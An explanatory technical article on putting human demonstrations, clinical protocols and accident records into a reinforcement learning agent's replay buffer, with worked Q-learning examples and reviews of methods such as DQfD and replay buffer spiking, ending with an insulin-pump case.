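# Putting human expert knowledge into a reinforcement learning agent's experience replay for safety-critical tasks

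## What is experience replay, and how can human knowledge enter it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by acting and observing the results. It receives a numerical reward after each action, rather than being told the right one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Experience replay lets the agent learn from less data by storing its past steps and training on them repeatedly. Engineers can add other steps to this record, such as those taken by a surgeon, prescribed by a treatment protocol or copied from an accident register, and the agent can learn from them in the same way. The idea appeals most in fields such as driving and medicine, where it is too dangerous to let an agent learn only from its own mistakes.

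### States, actions and values

At each step the agent observes a state (a screen image, a set of vital signs), takes an action, receives a reward and reaches the next state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, with each later reward multiplied by a further factor of $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The action-value function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows a given policy afterwards. As François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) explain in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent given $Q$ for the best possible policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

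The agent does not know $Q$ at the start, so it has to estimate it. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, a new estimate based on the reward and the best value in the next state. The full expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error.

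A delivery cart at a crossing can either cross at full speed or slow down. Its current estimates are 2.0 for crossing fast and 0.5 for slowing, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. It crosses fast and hits a parked trolley, which leaves it standing still with a bent wheel. The reward is −8, and the best action in this new state has a value of −2. The target is −8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −9.8. The TD error is −9.8 − 2.0 = −11.8, and the new estimate for crossing fast is 2.0 + 0.1 × (−11.8) = 0.82.

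That is still above 0.5, so a cart that always takes the action with the higher value would cross fast again. If the cart had kept a record of the crash and applied the same update once more, the estimate would have dropped to −0.24, and slowing down would have had the higher value. The second update takes only a little computation and lets the cart learn this without breaking another wheel in a second crash.

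### Storing and reusing transitions

This kind of saving was an argument for experience replay from the beginning. Lin (1991) tested replay in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* as one of three ways to speed up slow learning algorithms. Lin (1992) gave a fuller account in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, objecting that the standard algorithms used each experience once and then threw it away, although some experiences are rare and others are costly to obtain because they involve damage.

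Experience replay stores transitions in a replay buffer. Each transition consists of a state, the action taken in it, the reward and the next state. Lin tested the method in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, where an agent had to gather fifteen pieces of food while four enemies chased it. Replay made learning much faster but did not significantly change the agents' final performance.

Lin also named two conditions under which replay does harm, and both matter more when the data come from people. The first is that the laws of the environment change quickly, which makes old transitions irrelevant or misleading. The second is that the agent trains too often on the same few transitions. For example, if an action brings a heavy penalty 80% of the time and nothing the other 20%, an agent that replays one penalty-free transition many times will come to treat the action as harmless.

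Replay became standard with the deep Q-network. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table of $Q$ values with a neural network and trained it to play seven video games from the screen image alone. The replay buffer held the million most recent frames. After each action, the algorithm drew a batch of 32 transitions uniformly at random and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Since it drew one batch for every transition it stored, each transition was used in about 32 updates on average before newer ones replaced it.

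Mnih and colleagues listed two other benefits besides reuse. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order makes similar updates many times in a row. Sampling at random breaks this correlation, which reduces the variance of the updates. It also damps a feedback loop between the agent's value estimates and the data it gathers. If moving left currently has the highest estimated value, the agent gathers data mostly from the left side of the screen. If the estimates then change to favour moving right, the data shift to the right as well, and the estimates can oscillate or diverge. A batch drawn from a long stretch of past behaviour changes much more slowly.

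Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the 2015 version of the system, reports that performance got much worse without replay. That version also computed its targets with an older copy of the network, updated only at intervals, which like replay was meant to keep learning stable. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, still explains the benefit of replay in these terms, but adds that later analysis of replay buffers has pointed to possible problems.

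Mnih and colleagues saw one weakness themselves. Uniform sampling gives every transition equal importance, and the buffer always overwrites the oldest ones. A near miss has no better chance of selection than an uneventful second, and it disappears on the same schedule. (Prioritised replay, which samples by a score instead, was a response to the first half of that complaint.)

### Whose actions can the agent learn from?

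A replay buffer contains actions that the agent would no longer choose. Human transitions (those from a person, a written protocol or an organisation's records) contain actions that the agent may never have chosen. Whether the agent can learn from them depends on the algorithm.

An on-policy method estimates how good the agent's current policy is from samples of what that policy does. Including other people's actions makes the samples unrepresentative of that policy. Lin gave the example of an agent that now takes a very good action in some state but once took a very bad one there. Replaying the bad action a few times lowers the estimated value of the state, even though the agent would no longer take that action.

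Off-policy learning avoids this. Q-learning attributes the bad outcome to the bad action and leaves the good action's value unchanged. Its update also doesn't depend on who chose the action. The reward and next state depend on the environment, and the target assumes that the best-valued action comes next, whatever the original actor did, so the same formula applies to a nurse's transitions and the agent's own.

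On-policy methods can still use such data if they correct for the difference, usually through importance sampling. McGill University's *Off-Policy Learning* defines this as weighting each return by the ratio of the trajectory's probabilities under the two policies. The ratios multiply across steps, so the weights can become very large. If the agent would take each recorded action with probability 0.9 and the human took it with probability 0.3, a single step gets a weight of 3 and a run of ten steps gets a weight of about 59,000. The method also requires coverage, which means that the recorded policy must sometimes take every action the agent's policy might take. A protocol that always prescribes the same drug in the same state does not meet this requirement wherever the agent would do something else. Clinicians also do not record how likely they were to choose differently, so someone has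 to estimate that probability.

Q-learning can learn from replayed actions that its current policy wouldn't choose, but this tolerance has limits once a neural network replaces the table, because adjusting the value of one state and action also changes the values of others. Lin found that Q-learning was much less sensitive to replaying such actions than the on-policy alternative, but it still performed badly when the agent replayed everything. Lin's agent therefore skipped actions that its current policy would almost never choose. The deep Q-network, introduced two decades later, did not filter out these actions.

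The $\max$ term creates a subtler problem because it is taken over every action in the next state, including actions that no human in the data took. The network can only extrapolate the values of those actions. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that such extrapolation can produce large errors and that the $\max$ tends to select the overestimates. Records of competent people contain few bad actions, so they provide little data to correct the value of a bad action when the network overestimates it.

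### The price of trial and error

The classical proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes a table of values and an agent that repeatedly tries all actions in all states. In a hospital, that would include giving repeated overdoses. In practice, agents explore less thoroughly, but they still start with random actions. Mnih and colleagues' agent chose every action at random at first, and the random share fell to 10% over the first million frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* (2019) reports experiments in which four agents acted at random for 200,000 frames to fill their buffers before training. Random play does little harm in a video game, but it would be unacceptable to fill a buffer by dosing patients at random or letting a trading program place random orders with a pension fund's money.

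"Safe reinforcement learning" can mean that the agent fails rarely during training or that its final policy is safe to use. An agent can achieve one without the other. A driving agent may crash ten thousand times in a simulator and still learn to drive very well, which is fine if the simulator is accurate. Another may train for months without an accident because a supervisor catches every error, then cause one on its first day without the supervisor.

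Published results often measure an agent's behavior either during training or after it, but not both. *System III* (Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate, 2023) argues that in safety-critical domains an agent must satisfy its constraints while it learns, but its results table reports constraint satisfaction at evaluation. Its method satisfied the constraints 95% of the time and earned three quarters of the best return. PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraints, earned the full return but satisfied them 16% of the time. *Embedding High-Level Knowledge into DQNs to Learn Faster and More Safely* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2020) instead reports the average reward per episode during training. Its figure for a small maze with traps shows the agent doing much better than an ordinary deep Q-network in the early stage, when the ordinary network is still walking into the traps.

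### Five places to put human knowledge

Human knowledge can also go straight into the network's weights instead of the replay data, as Silva and Gombolay (2021) showed in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*. They asked people for a decision tree and translated it into a neural network, node by node. For a cart that must balance a pole, the advice "if the cart is right of centre, move left" becomes a weight of 1 on the cart's position, a threshold of 0 and a preference for moving left. When the cart is 2 units right of centre, the untrained network moves left with probability 0.88. Ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts the weight, threshold and preference. In a user study, trees from untrained participants raised expected reward over the baselines by more than 80% before the network was trained and by more than 60% afterwards.

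A more familiar way to add human knowledge is through the reward. Lin gave the agent −1.0 for dying and 0.4 for food because staying alive mattered more, and picked the 0.4 by trying a few values. Barez and colleagues instead let experts write logical formulas, for example that the distance to every hazard must exceed some minimum. A second network predicts the next state, and the agent earns an extra point if the predicted state satisfies the formula. The constraint therefore still reaches the agent as reward, and it is only as reliable as the prediction.

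Gao and colleagues' rule-interposing learning applies rules to the agent's choice of action. Each rule pairs a condition with a set of permitted actions. If the agent picks an action outside the set, the program executes a permitted one instead. Safety rules always apply, while rules meant to speed up learning apply with a probability that decays over time.

| Route | What people supply | Can it block an action? | What can later learning do to it? |
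|---|---|---|---|
| Network weights (Silva and Gombolay) | A decision tree | No; it sets starting probabilities | Change every weight |
| Reward (Lin) | A number for each outcome | No | Leave it in place, but accept a penalty for a larger gain |
| Logical constraints (Barez and colleagues) | Formulas about states | No; a violation forfeits reward | The same trade |
| Overriding rules (Gao and colleagues) | Conditions and permitted actions | Yes | Nothing, if the rule is a safety rule |
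| Replay data (Lin) | Transitions | No | Outweigh or overwrite them |

Only the overriding rule comes close to guaranteeing safety, and only against dangers that someone foresaw and that the program can detect. However, an agent that never executes the forbidden action never stores its consequences, so its estimate for that action stays a guess. If the rule is removed after training, the agent has to rely on that guess.

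### Influence without a veto

The 1992 paper already included human transitions. Lin played the survival game by hand and recorded two complete games as "taught lessons", which the agents replayed in the same way as their own experience. An imitation learner would copy the teacher's choices, but these agents used their usual update to estimate the value of each demonstrated action, which could be low. The teacher can therefore be imperfect, and even bad examples are useful. This mattered to Lin because people and robots have different sensors, so the best action for a person may not be the best for a robot that cannot sense what the person saw.

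The crossing example shows the drawback of that openness. Suppose engineers seed the cart's buffer, which means placing human transitions there before the cart starts to act, and they use a record of somebody else's crash. Two updates lower the estimate for crossing fast from 2.0 to −0.24, and the cart now slows down without ever having hit anything. But if it still acts at random one time in ten, it will cross fast on one visit in twenty. If three such crossings go well, each with a target of 3, the estimate rises to 0.08, then 0.37, then 0.64, and crossing fast is the preferred action again.

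Each draw of the crash record lowers the estimate for crossing fast, so the estimate depends on how often the crash is drawn relative to other samples. François-Lavet and colleagues note that, with a squared error, the estimate tends towards the average of its targets. If a fraction $p$ of the cart's training samples for crossing fast come from the crash record, the estimate settles near $3 - 12.8p$. Slowing down has the higher estimate only while $p$ is above roughly one fifth, and crashes are far rarer than that in real crossings. An engineer who wants a cautious cart must either deliberately keep the crash heavily over-represented in the samples or give it a much larger penalty. The second option changes the reward itself, which no amount of replay data can do.

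Human transitions act as a "prior" in the sense that they give learning a starting bias, not in the Bayesian sense of a probability distribution that evidence updates by a fixed rule. The strength and duration of this bias depend on engineering choices: how many human transitions there are, how often the algorithm draws them, and whether anything protects them from deletion. Lin deliberately made the bias fade by lowering the probability of replaying each taught lesson from 0.5 to 0.1 during training. In an ordinary buffer of a million transitions, with no protection, the human transitions are all gone once the agent has stored a million steps of its own. Any remaining influence is in the network's weights, where further training can change it.

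## What does seeding the buffer do to exploration and learning?

A starting bias helps most when the agent would otherwise find nothing to learn from. Suppose a task takes ten steps, each step offers five options, and only one option at each step is right. An agent choosing at random completes the task with probability $(1/5)^{10}$, or about once in 9.8 million tries. After ten million tries, it still has a 36% chance of never having succeeded.

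If a task gives a reward only at the end, all failed attempts look alike. If the Q-table also starts at zero, every Q-learning target from those attempts is zero, and so is every TD error. The agent therefore keeps choosing actions at random, no matter how many times it replays the failures.

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which appears in most of the experiments below, poses a harder version of this problem. To reach the first reward, a key, the player must climb down two ladders, cross a suspended platform, jump over a monster and climb another ladder (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016, *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*). The agent picks one of 18 actions every four frames. It receives no penalty for standing still, so an agent that has not found the key can fill its buffer with transitions in which nothing happens.

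### How one success spreads backwards

Seeding gives the agent a success it did not have to find. A shorter version of the task has four doors in a row, with five buttons at each. One button opens the door and the others end the attempt. Opening the fourth door earns a reward of 1. An engineer who knows the buttons records one successful run and puts its four transitions in the buffer. The agent replays them repeatedly from first to last, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and all values starting at zero.

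On the first pass, only the fourth transition has a reward, so only its value changes, from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. On the second pass, the target for the third transition is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its value rises to 0.225. With each pass, the value spreads one transition further back.

| Value of the right button | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Door 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
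| After pass 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After pass 4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| After many passes | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

After 16 updates, the right button has the highest value at every door. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action would open all four doors on its first real try. An agent pressing buttons at random would do that on average once in 625 tries.

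Seeding the buffer also changes where the agent explores. On the ten-step task, an agent that has learned the demonstrated route but still acts at random one time in ten picks the right option with probability 0.92 at each step, so it completes 43% of its tries. Its random choices fall all along the route, including near the end, which an unseeded agent almost never reaches. These choices can lead it to improvements on the demonstration.

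The seeded agent explores less away from the demonstrated path, which can make a better solution harder to find. Suppose the task also has a five-step shortcut that begins with a different first choice. A purely random agent finds the shortcut once in 3,125 tries on average. The seeded agent makes that first choice only 2% of the time and then has to guess the other four, so it needs 31,250 tries on average, ten times as many.

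Value spreads more slowly in a buffer of realistic size. If the four seeded transitions sit among 100,000 others and the agent draws batches of 32 uniformly, it draws each one about once in 3,125 batches. It has to draw the fourth door's transition first, then the third's, the second's and the first's, which takes about 12,500 batches on average. Replaying the run in reverse order would spread the value in a single pass. Another remedy is the $n$-step return, which adds up the rewards of $n$ recorded steps before using an estimate for the rest. With $n = 4$, the first door's target is $0.9^3 = 0.73$ the first time its transition is drawn.

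### Five and a half hours of human play

Hosu and Rebedea replayed human transitions directly to an agent learning Montezuma's Revenge, and called the method human experience replay. They recorded 1.2 million frames of human play, about 5.5 hours, and kept them in a second buffer next to the agent's own. Every batch of 32 contained 16 human transitions and 16 of the agent's. They trained the agent for 15 million frames.

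Hosu and Rebedea's agent scored 218 points. An agent that pressed buttons at random scored 177.1, because each test game started from a position that a human had reached and some of those positions had a reward nearby. Hosu and Rebedea attributed their agent's low score to the game's sparse rewards, because even the human data contained too few transitions that led to points. Human play made up half of every batch, so a shortage of human data in training can't have been the cause. However, they tested only one game and did not vary the share of human data.

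Their other method, human checkpoint replay, did better without putting any human transitions in the buffer. The agent starts each game from one of 100 positions saved during human play, so random actions are sometimes enough to reach a reward. It scored 379.1 on Montezuma's Revenge, but it trained for 50 million frames, more than three times as long, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The method also needs a simulator that can restore any saved state, and a real patient can't be returned to an earlier state.

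### A hundred clumsy phone calls

*BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2016) reported a much larger effect from much less data. Its agent had to book cinema tickets by conversing with a simulated user. At each turn it chose among 39 actions, such as asking for the date or naming a theatre. The agent gained 40 points for a booking that satisfied the user, lost 10 for a failure, and lost 1 for every turn.

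An agent that never books a ticket sees only penalties, so it can learn at most to fail in fewer turns. To expose the agents to the 40-point reward for success, Lipton and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based program that succeeded in 18.3% of its dialogues. Before training, they ran it for 100 dialogues and put them all in the buffer, a technique they named replay buffer spiking. At the program's average success rate, about 18 of those dialogues would be successes. The transitions count as human because people wrote the rules, although the program was not an expert.

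Lipton and colleagues report that without the seeded dialogues, no agent of any kind succeeded even once. Training lasted 400 rounds of 50 dialogues, or 20,000 attempts. With them, an ordinary deep Q-network ended up succeeding in 27% of its dialogues. They found that even one successful dialogue in the buffer could be enough to start learning.

The best agent in the comparison reached a 50% success rate from the same kind of seed. It kept a probability distribution over its network's weights and acted on one sampled set at a time, so it tried actions whose value was still uncertain. The seed made learning possible for both agents, and the difference between 27% and 50% came from what each did afterwards. In tests with real users, their success rates were 29% and 46%.

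With 1,000 seeded dialogues instead of 100, the agent learned quickly but performed worse in the long run. Lipton and colleagues also remarked in the same paper that the agents were insensitive to the exact number of seeded dialogues, but this can only hold for modest changes. They suggested discarding the seeded dialogues once the agent passes some level of performance, but left this for later work. More than four fifths of those dialogues would have been failures by a poor policy, so they plausibly stopped being useful early on.

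### Values that nobody has checked

All values in the four-door example start at zero, which avoids the overestimates that the $\max$ term tends to pick out. A neural network's random initial weights give every action an arbitrary value, and some of those values are high.

In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) call the values of actions the demonstrator never tried ungrounded, because no data support them. Suppose the demonstrator's action in some state has a correct value of 0.8, but the network assigns 1.2 to an untried action. Q-learning uses the higher value, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, the target for the previous step is 1.08 instead of 0.72. One step further back, it is 0.97 instead of 0.65. The updates spread this error to earlier states in the same way that they spread real rewards. An Atari agent has 18 actions, so a state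 that the demonstrator visited once has 17 ungrounded values.

An agent that can act will eventually correct this mistake by trying the action with the value of 1.2, getting a poor result and storing it. Lipton and colleagues' agents could learn this way because a failed booking brought only a ten-point penalty. An agent that trains only on recorded data cannot correct the mistake this way, and an agent on a hospital ward would be trying the action on a patient.

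Hester and colleagues' remedy was a large-margin loss, an extra term that the network has to minimise on demonstrated transitions:

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[\,Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\,\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $l(a_E,a)$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. In the example, the demonstrator's action contributes 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 to the maximum and the untried action contributes 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the loss is 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. The loss reaches zero only when the value of the demonstrator's action exceeds every other action's value by at least 0.8, for instance when the untried action's value has fallen to 0. The target for the previous step is then 0.72, the correct value.

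The margin loss constrains only the gap between the actions' values. Values of 100.8 and 100 would give the same margin loss, so the network still needs the ordinary TD loss to keep its values consistent with the rewards and with each other. The new value of 0 is also not based on any experience of the untried action. That action may be better than the demonstrated one, but the agent starts out ranking it lower and has to try it by chance to find out.

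The margin loss formula also contains no reward, so it pushes the value of the recorded action above every alternative even if that action led to a collision. It therefore suits only records of people acting well. An engineer who seeds the buffer with accidents must switch off the margin loss for those transitions and rely on the TD loss, which accounts for the outcome.

### How Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations works

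The algorithm that Hester and colleagues built around this loss, DQfD for short, trains the network on a weighted sum of four terms:

$$J = J_1 + J_{10} + J_E + 10^{-5} J_w$$

- $J_1$ is the squared one-step TD error in its "double" form. The current network chooses the best next action and an older copy supplies its value, which reduces overestimation.
- $J_{10}$ is the same kind of error for a ten-step return.
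- $J_E$ is the margin loss.
- $J_w$ penalises large network weights, so that the network does not simply memorise a small set of demonstrations.

Training then runs as follows.

1. Place the demonstrations in the replay buffer.
2. Before the agent acts at all, make 750,000 updates on batches of demonstrations, using all four terms.
3. Let the agent act. It takes its best-valued action 99% of the time and a random one otherwise.
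4. Store each new transition. When the buffer is full, overwrite the agent's oldest transition and never a demonstration.
5. After each action, draw a batch from the whole buffer by prioritised replay, in which demonstrations get a bonus, and update the network. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations in the batch.
6. Every 10,000 updates, refresh the older copy of the network that supplies the targets.

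Steps 2 and 6 show why the ten-step return matters. Targets come from a copy of the network that stays fixed for 10,000 updates, so one-step updates can move a reward back only one step during each period, apart from any generalisation between similar states. Pre-training contains 75 such periods, so one-step updates would carry a reward back about 75 steps and ten-step returns about 750. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge can be several hundred steps apart.

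The demonstrations came from one person who played each of 42 Atari games between three and twelve times, producing between 5,574 and 75,472 transitions per game. The agent then collected about a thousand times as many of its own. Hester and colleagues also had to change the reward, because earlier agents clipped every reward to at most 1, which made a reward of 25,000 in the game Private Eye worth no more than one of 10. A human who goes for the larger reward looks irrational on that scale. Their agent used the logarithm of the reward instead, which turns the two amounts into about 10.1 and 2.4.

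### An early lead that does not always last

Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a strong agent without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best human demonstration on 14 games, while an agent that only copied the demonstrations never did. For real-world tasks, the early lead is the most important of these results because, as Hester and colleagues point out, an agent may never get hundreds of millions of steps.

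It says less about where the agents ended up. In Hester and colleagues' table of each agent's best three-million-step stretch, the agent without demonstrations has the higher score on 22 of the 42 games. Many of those differences are tiny. Some are not, in either direction:

| Game | Human demonstrations (worst to best) | DQfD | Agent without demonstrations | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
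| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 4,638 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 42,457 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Pitfall | 3,662 to 47,821 | 57 | 0 | 183 |
| Road Runner | 8,400 to 20,200 | 50,200 | 51,688 | 8,795 |
| Video Pinball | 8,409 to 32,420 | 19,123 | 101,340 | 10,656 |

In the first three games, random exploration finds almost nothing, and the agent needs demonstrations to score at all. Even with them, it stays far below the person it learned from, and in Pitfall and Private Eye plain copying did slightly better. In Road Runner, DQfD found a way of scoring that no human in the data used, despite having the smallest set of demonstrations of any game. It led for the first 36 million steps before the agent without demonstrations caught up. In Video Pinball, however, the agent with demonstrations finished with less than a fifth of the other's score. This fits the arithmetic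 of the shortcut, although Hester and colleagues did not test whether the demonstrations held the agent back.

An ablation on two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Q-Bert, removed one loss at a time to test which mattered. Without the margin loss the agent started much lower and improved more slowly, as the argument about ungrounded values predicts. Removing the ten-step return hurt the early scores nearly as much.

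Hester and colleagues also rebuilt the two 2016 designs with prioritised replay and ten-step returns, to make the comparison fair, and gave them the same demonstrations. Both did worse than DQfD on both games. A third design, which used a different supervised loss from DQfD's, came much closer. They concluded that just filling the buffer with demonstrations doesn't give a similar benefit and can do harm.

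That conclusion seems to conflict with the cinema-ticket results, where filling the buffer raised the share of successful bookings from zero to half. The most likely reason is that the tasks differ in length. A booking is a short conversation, so the reward has to propagate back through only a few steps, and the agent can soon test any action that the network overrates. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward has to propagate back through hundreds of steps, and at each one the demonstrations ground the value of the demonstrated action but not the values of the other 17.

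### Is the supervised loss always necessary?

A year later, the same laboratory published a follow-up, *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018). It kept the permanent demonstrations but dropped pre-training, so the agent learned from a mixture of demonstrations and its own experience from the start. The researchers applied the margin loss only to the single best human episode, and they had 128 copies of the agent play at once, all feeding one buffer.

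Pohlen and colleagues' agent scored 29,384 points on Montezuma's Revenge against DQfD's 4,638, and 3,997 on Pitfall against 57. Removing the margin loss entirely made no significant difference on the six games they checked. They thought this was most likely because the loss had covered only one episode. The 128 actors may also have contributed, since they try far more actions per hour and would soon correct values that weren't grounded in experience. If so, the margin loss is a substitute for exploration, and it matters most in tasks where exploration is dangerous.

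Removing the demonstrations themselves had a much larger effect, but the direction varied by game. Scores collapsed on the games with rare rewards. On Seaquest, which an agent can explore well by itself, the agent without demonstrations did as well or better. That agent also explored more randomly than the others, so the missing demonstrations may not be the only cause of these differences. Pohlen and colleagues concluded that the bias from expert data helps in some games and harms in others, and the 2017 scores are consistent with that.

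### What newer designs keep and what they replace

*Rainbow-DemoRL* (Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov, 2026) compared three families of methods: those that train directly on the recorded transitions, those that first learn a policy or value function from them and then fine-tune it, and those that use the learned policy for reference actions. Two simple choices consistently beat more complex pre-training with offline reinforcement learning: reusing the recorded transitions directly, as Lin did with his taught lessons, and starting from behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to copy the demonstrated actions. DQfD's pre-training was more elaborate, but it started out better than pure copying on 31 of its 42 games, so the extra TD terms helped there.

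Further training can ruin a policy that starts out good. Hester and colleagues argued that pre-training needed all four losses for what the network had learned to survive the switch to new data. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) still found existing algorithms rapidly "unlearning" their initial policy. To prevent this, they changed the policy's architecture, while still pre-training the policy and keeping the demonstrations in the buffer. They report the best results so far on several sets of simulated robot-manipulation tasks with rare rewards.

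Recent work lets the stored demonstrations change during training. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) improves a pre-trained robot controller using a separate demonstration buffer, which supplies half of each batch. The buffer holds corrections that people made while the robot worked and the robot's own 20 fastest successes, with each faster run replacing a slower one. This removes the limit that a fixed set of human examples might place on performance, but speed is a narrow measure of quality. A run that saves half a second by passing the robot's arm close to someone's hand would count as a better demonstration, unless the definition of success rules that out.

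Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, went furthest by removing the human altogether. They object that recorded demonstrations are fixed, limited in variety and often mediocre, and that good ones can be too costly or dangerous to collect. Their buffer starts empty. As it fills with the agent's own transitions, a second network learns to generate similar actions while favouring those with high estimated values. For each state, this network proposes ten actions, and the algorithm treats the one with the highest estimate as the expert action. Training then pushes the policy towards both higher estimated value and the expert action.

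The second signal does the same job as DQfD's supervised loss, but its weight starts at 1 and shrinks by 3% every 20,000 steps, leaving about 5% after two million. When the two signals already agree closely, the algorithm drops the supervised one. Gao, Zhao and colleagues found that shrinking the weight by only 1% at a time, which would leave 37% after two million steps, clearly lowered performance. This is consistent with Lin's decision to replay his taught lessons less and less often, and with Lipton and colleagues' suggestion to discard theirs.

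On eight simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, the method beat the standard algorithm it was built on by an average of 51% after 200,000 steps and 26% after two million. On a four-legged robot, however, it was behind at 200,000 steps. Training took 11.7 hours, compared with 5.4 for the standard algorithm. Guiding an agent with its own past actions can also fail. A rival method in the same comparison pulled the policy towards the nearest action already in the buffer, and on the pole-balancing task it finished with a score of 2, where the others scored 900 or more. Gao, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the actions it found there early in training were too poor and too alike.

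Despite its name, the expert behaviour prior contains no knowledge from outside the agent, so it isn't human knowledge under the definition used here. It can help an agent make better use of past successes, but it cannot warn of an accident the agent has never experienced. Its inventors leave safety-critical settings to future work. It also would not help on the ten-step task at the start of this section. Until the agent finds the reward by luck, nothing in its buffer marks one option as better than another, so the ten proposals would also be guesses.

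## How can clinical protocols and risk records be turned into replay data?

Hospitals, airlines and factories know a great deal about danger, but they rarely record it as the transitions a replay buffer stores. Each transition contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state, while a clinical protocol gives rules for what to do when a patient is in a certain condition. Someone has to supply the parts that the rule lacks, and those choices can matter more than the rule itself.

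### One insulin rule, taken apart

People with type 1 diabetes take insulin by injection or pump to keep their blood glucose between about 70 and 180 mg/dL. Too much insulin pushes glucose dangerously low, so a simple safety rule for a pump is "if glucose is below 70 mg/dL, suspend insulin".

To store this rule as a transition, an engineer must first define the state. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses four variables: the current glucose level, the insulin infusion rate, the time of day and any carbohydrates eaten since the last observation. The action is a new infusion rate, and each step lasts ten minutes. The rule covers only a small part of this information.

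| Part of the transition | What the rule supplies | What is missing, and who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| State | Glucose is below 70 | The exact reading and the other three variables: a patient record or a simulator |
| Action | An infusion rate of 0 | How long the suspension lasts: a record or a designer |
| Reward | Nothing | A formula for scoring outcomes: a designer |
| Next state | Nothing | The patient's condition ten minutes later: a record or a simulator |

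*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose state contains 15 numbers from a glucose sensor, including the twelve readings from the hour before a meal, and none about insulin. Yet a glucose reading of 68 is more dangerous if the patient has just had a large dose. A safety layer outside the agent accounts for this by estimating how much insulin is still active in the body and suspending the infusion when the amount gets too close to a limit.

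For the reward, Frost and colleagues adapted an existing index of glucose risk. With $x$ as the glucose level,

$$g(x) = 15.09\,\big(\ln(x)^{1.084} - 5.381\big)^2, \qquad R(x) = \max\big(5.1 - g(x),\; 10\,(5.1 - g(x))\big)$$

The reward is positive in the healthy range, where the formula multiplies it by ten, and negative outside it.

Suppose a patient's glucose is 65 when the pump stops. The insulin already under her skin keeps working, so the next three readings are 58, 64 and 72. The formula scores them −4.88, −2.15 and 5.50. The rule applied at 65, 58 and 64, so the engineer stores those three transitions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and all values starting at zero, Q-learning eventually gives suspending insulin at 65 a value of −4.88 + 0.99 × (−2.15 + 0.99 × 5.50) = −1.6. The value of continuing insulin at 65 stays at zero because nobody tried it. From three correct applications of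 the rule, the agent therefore learns to prefer giving insulin to a patient whose glucose is already too low.

Adding one more transition reverses the preference. If the reading after 72 is 100, with a reward of 47.8, the value of suspending at 65 rises to about 45. But the rule doesn't apply at 72, so a person or a program has to choose the pump's action there. Whether the agent learns the rule or its opposite depends on how long the engineer keeps recording after the rule stops applying.

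### Running the protocol as a controller

The simplest way to get complete transitions is to write the protocol as a program, run it on simulated patients and log every step. Lipton and colleagues did the same with their rule-based program for booking cinema tickets. Diabetes researchers usually use the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of virtual patients that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal tests.

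*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) used this simulator to produce demonstrations from a PID controller, a standard algorithm in commercial insulin devices. The controller sets the dose from the current glucose error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. A simple calculator added doses for meals. The agent then trained offline, learning from the fixed log without treating anyone itself. An earlier study with 30 virtual patients, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (2022), reported that offline learning raised time in the healthy range from 61.6% under the strongest existing method to 65.3%, with no increase in low-glucose events.

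A log of this kind has every part of every transition, but it leaves out the situations the protocol prevents. A good controller rarely lets glucose fall to 45, so the log contains few examples of how to recover from 45. It also leaves out the exceptions people make. For example, a nurse who knows lunch is coming may leave the pump running at a glucose of 69.

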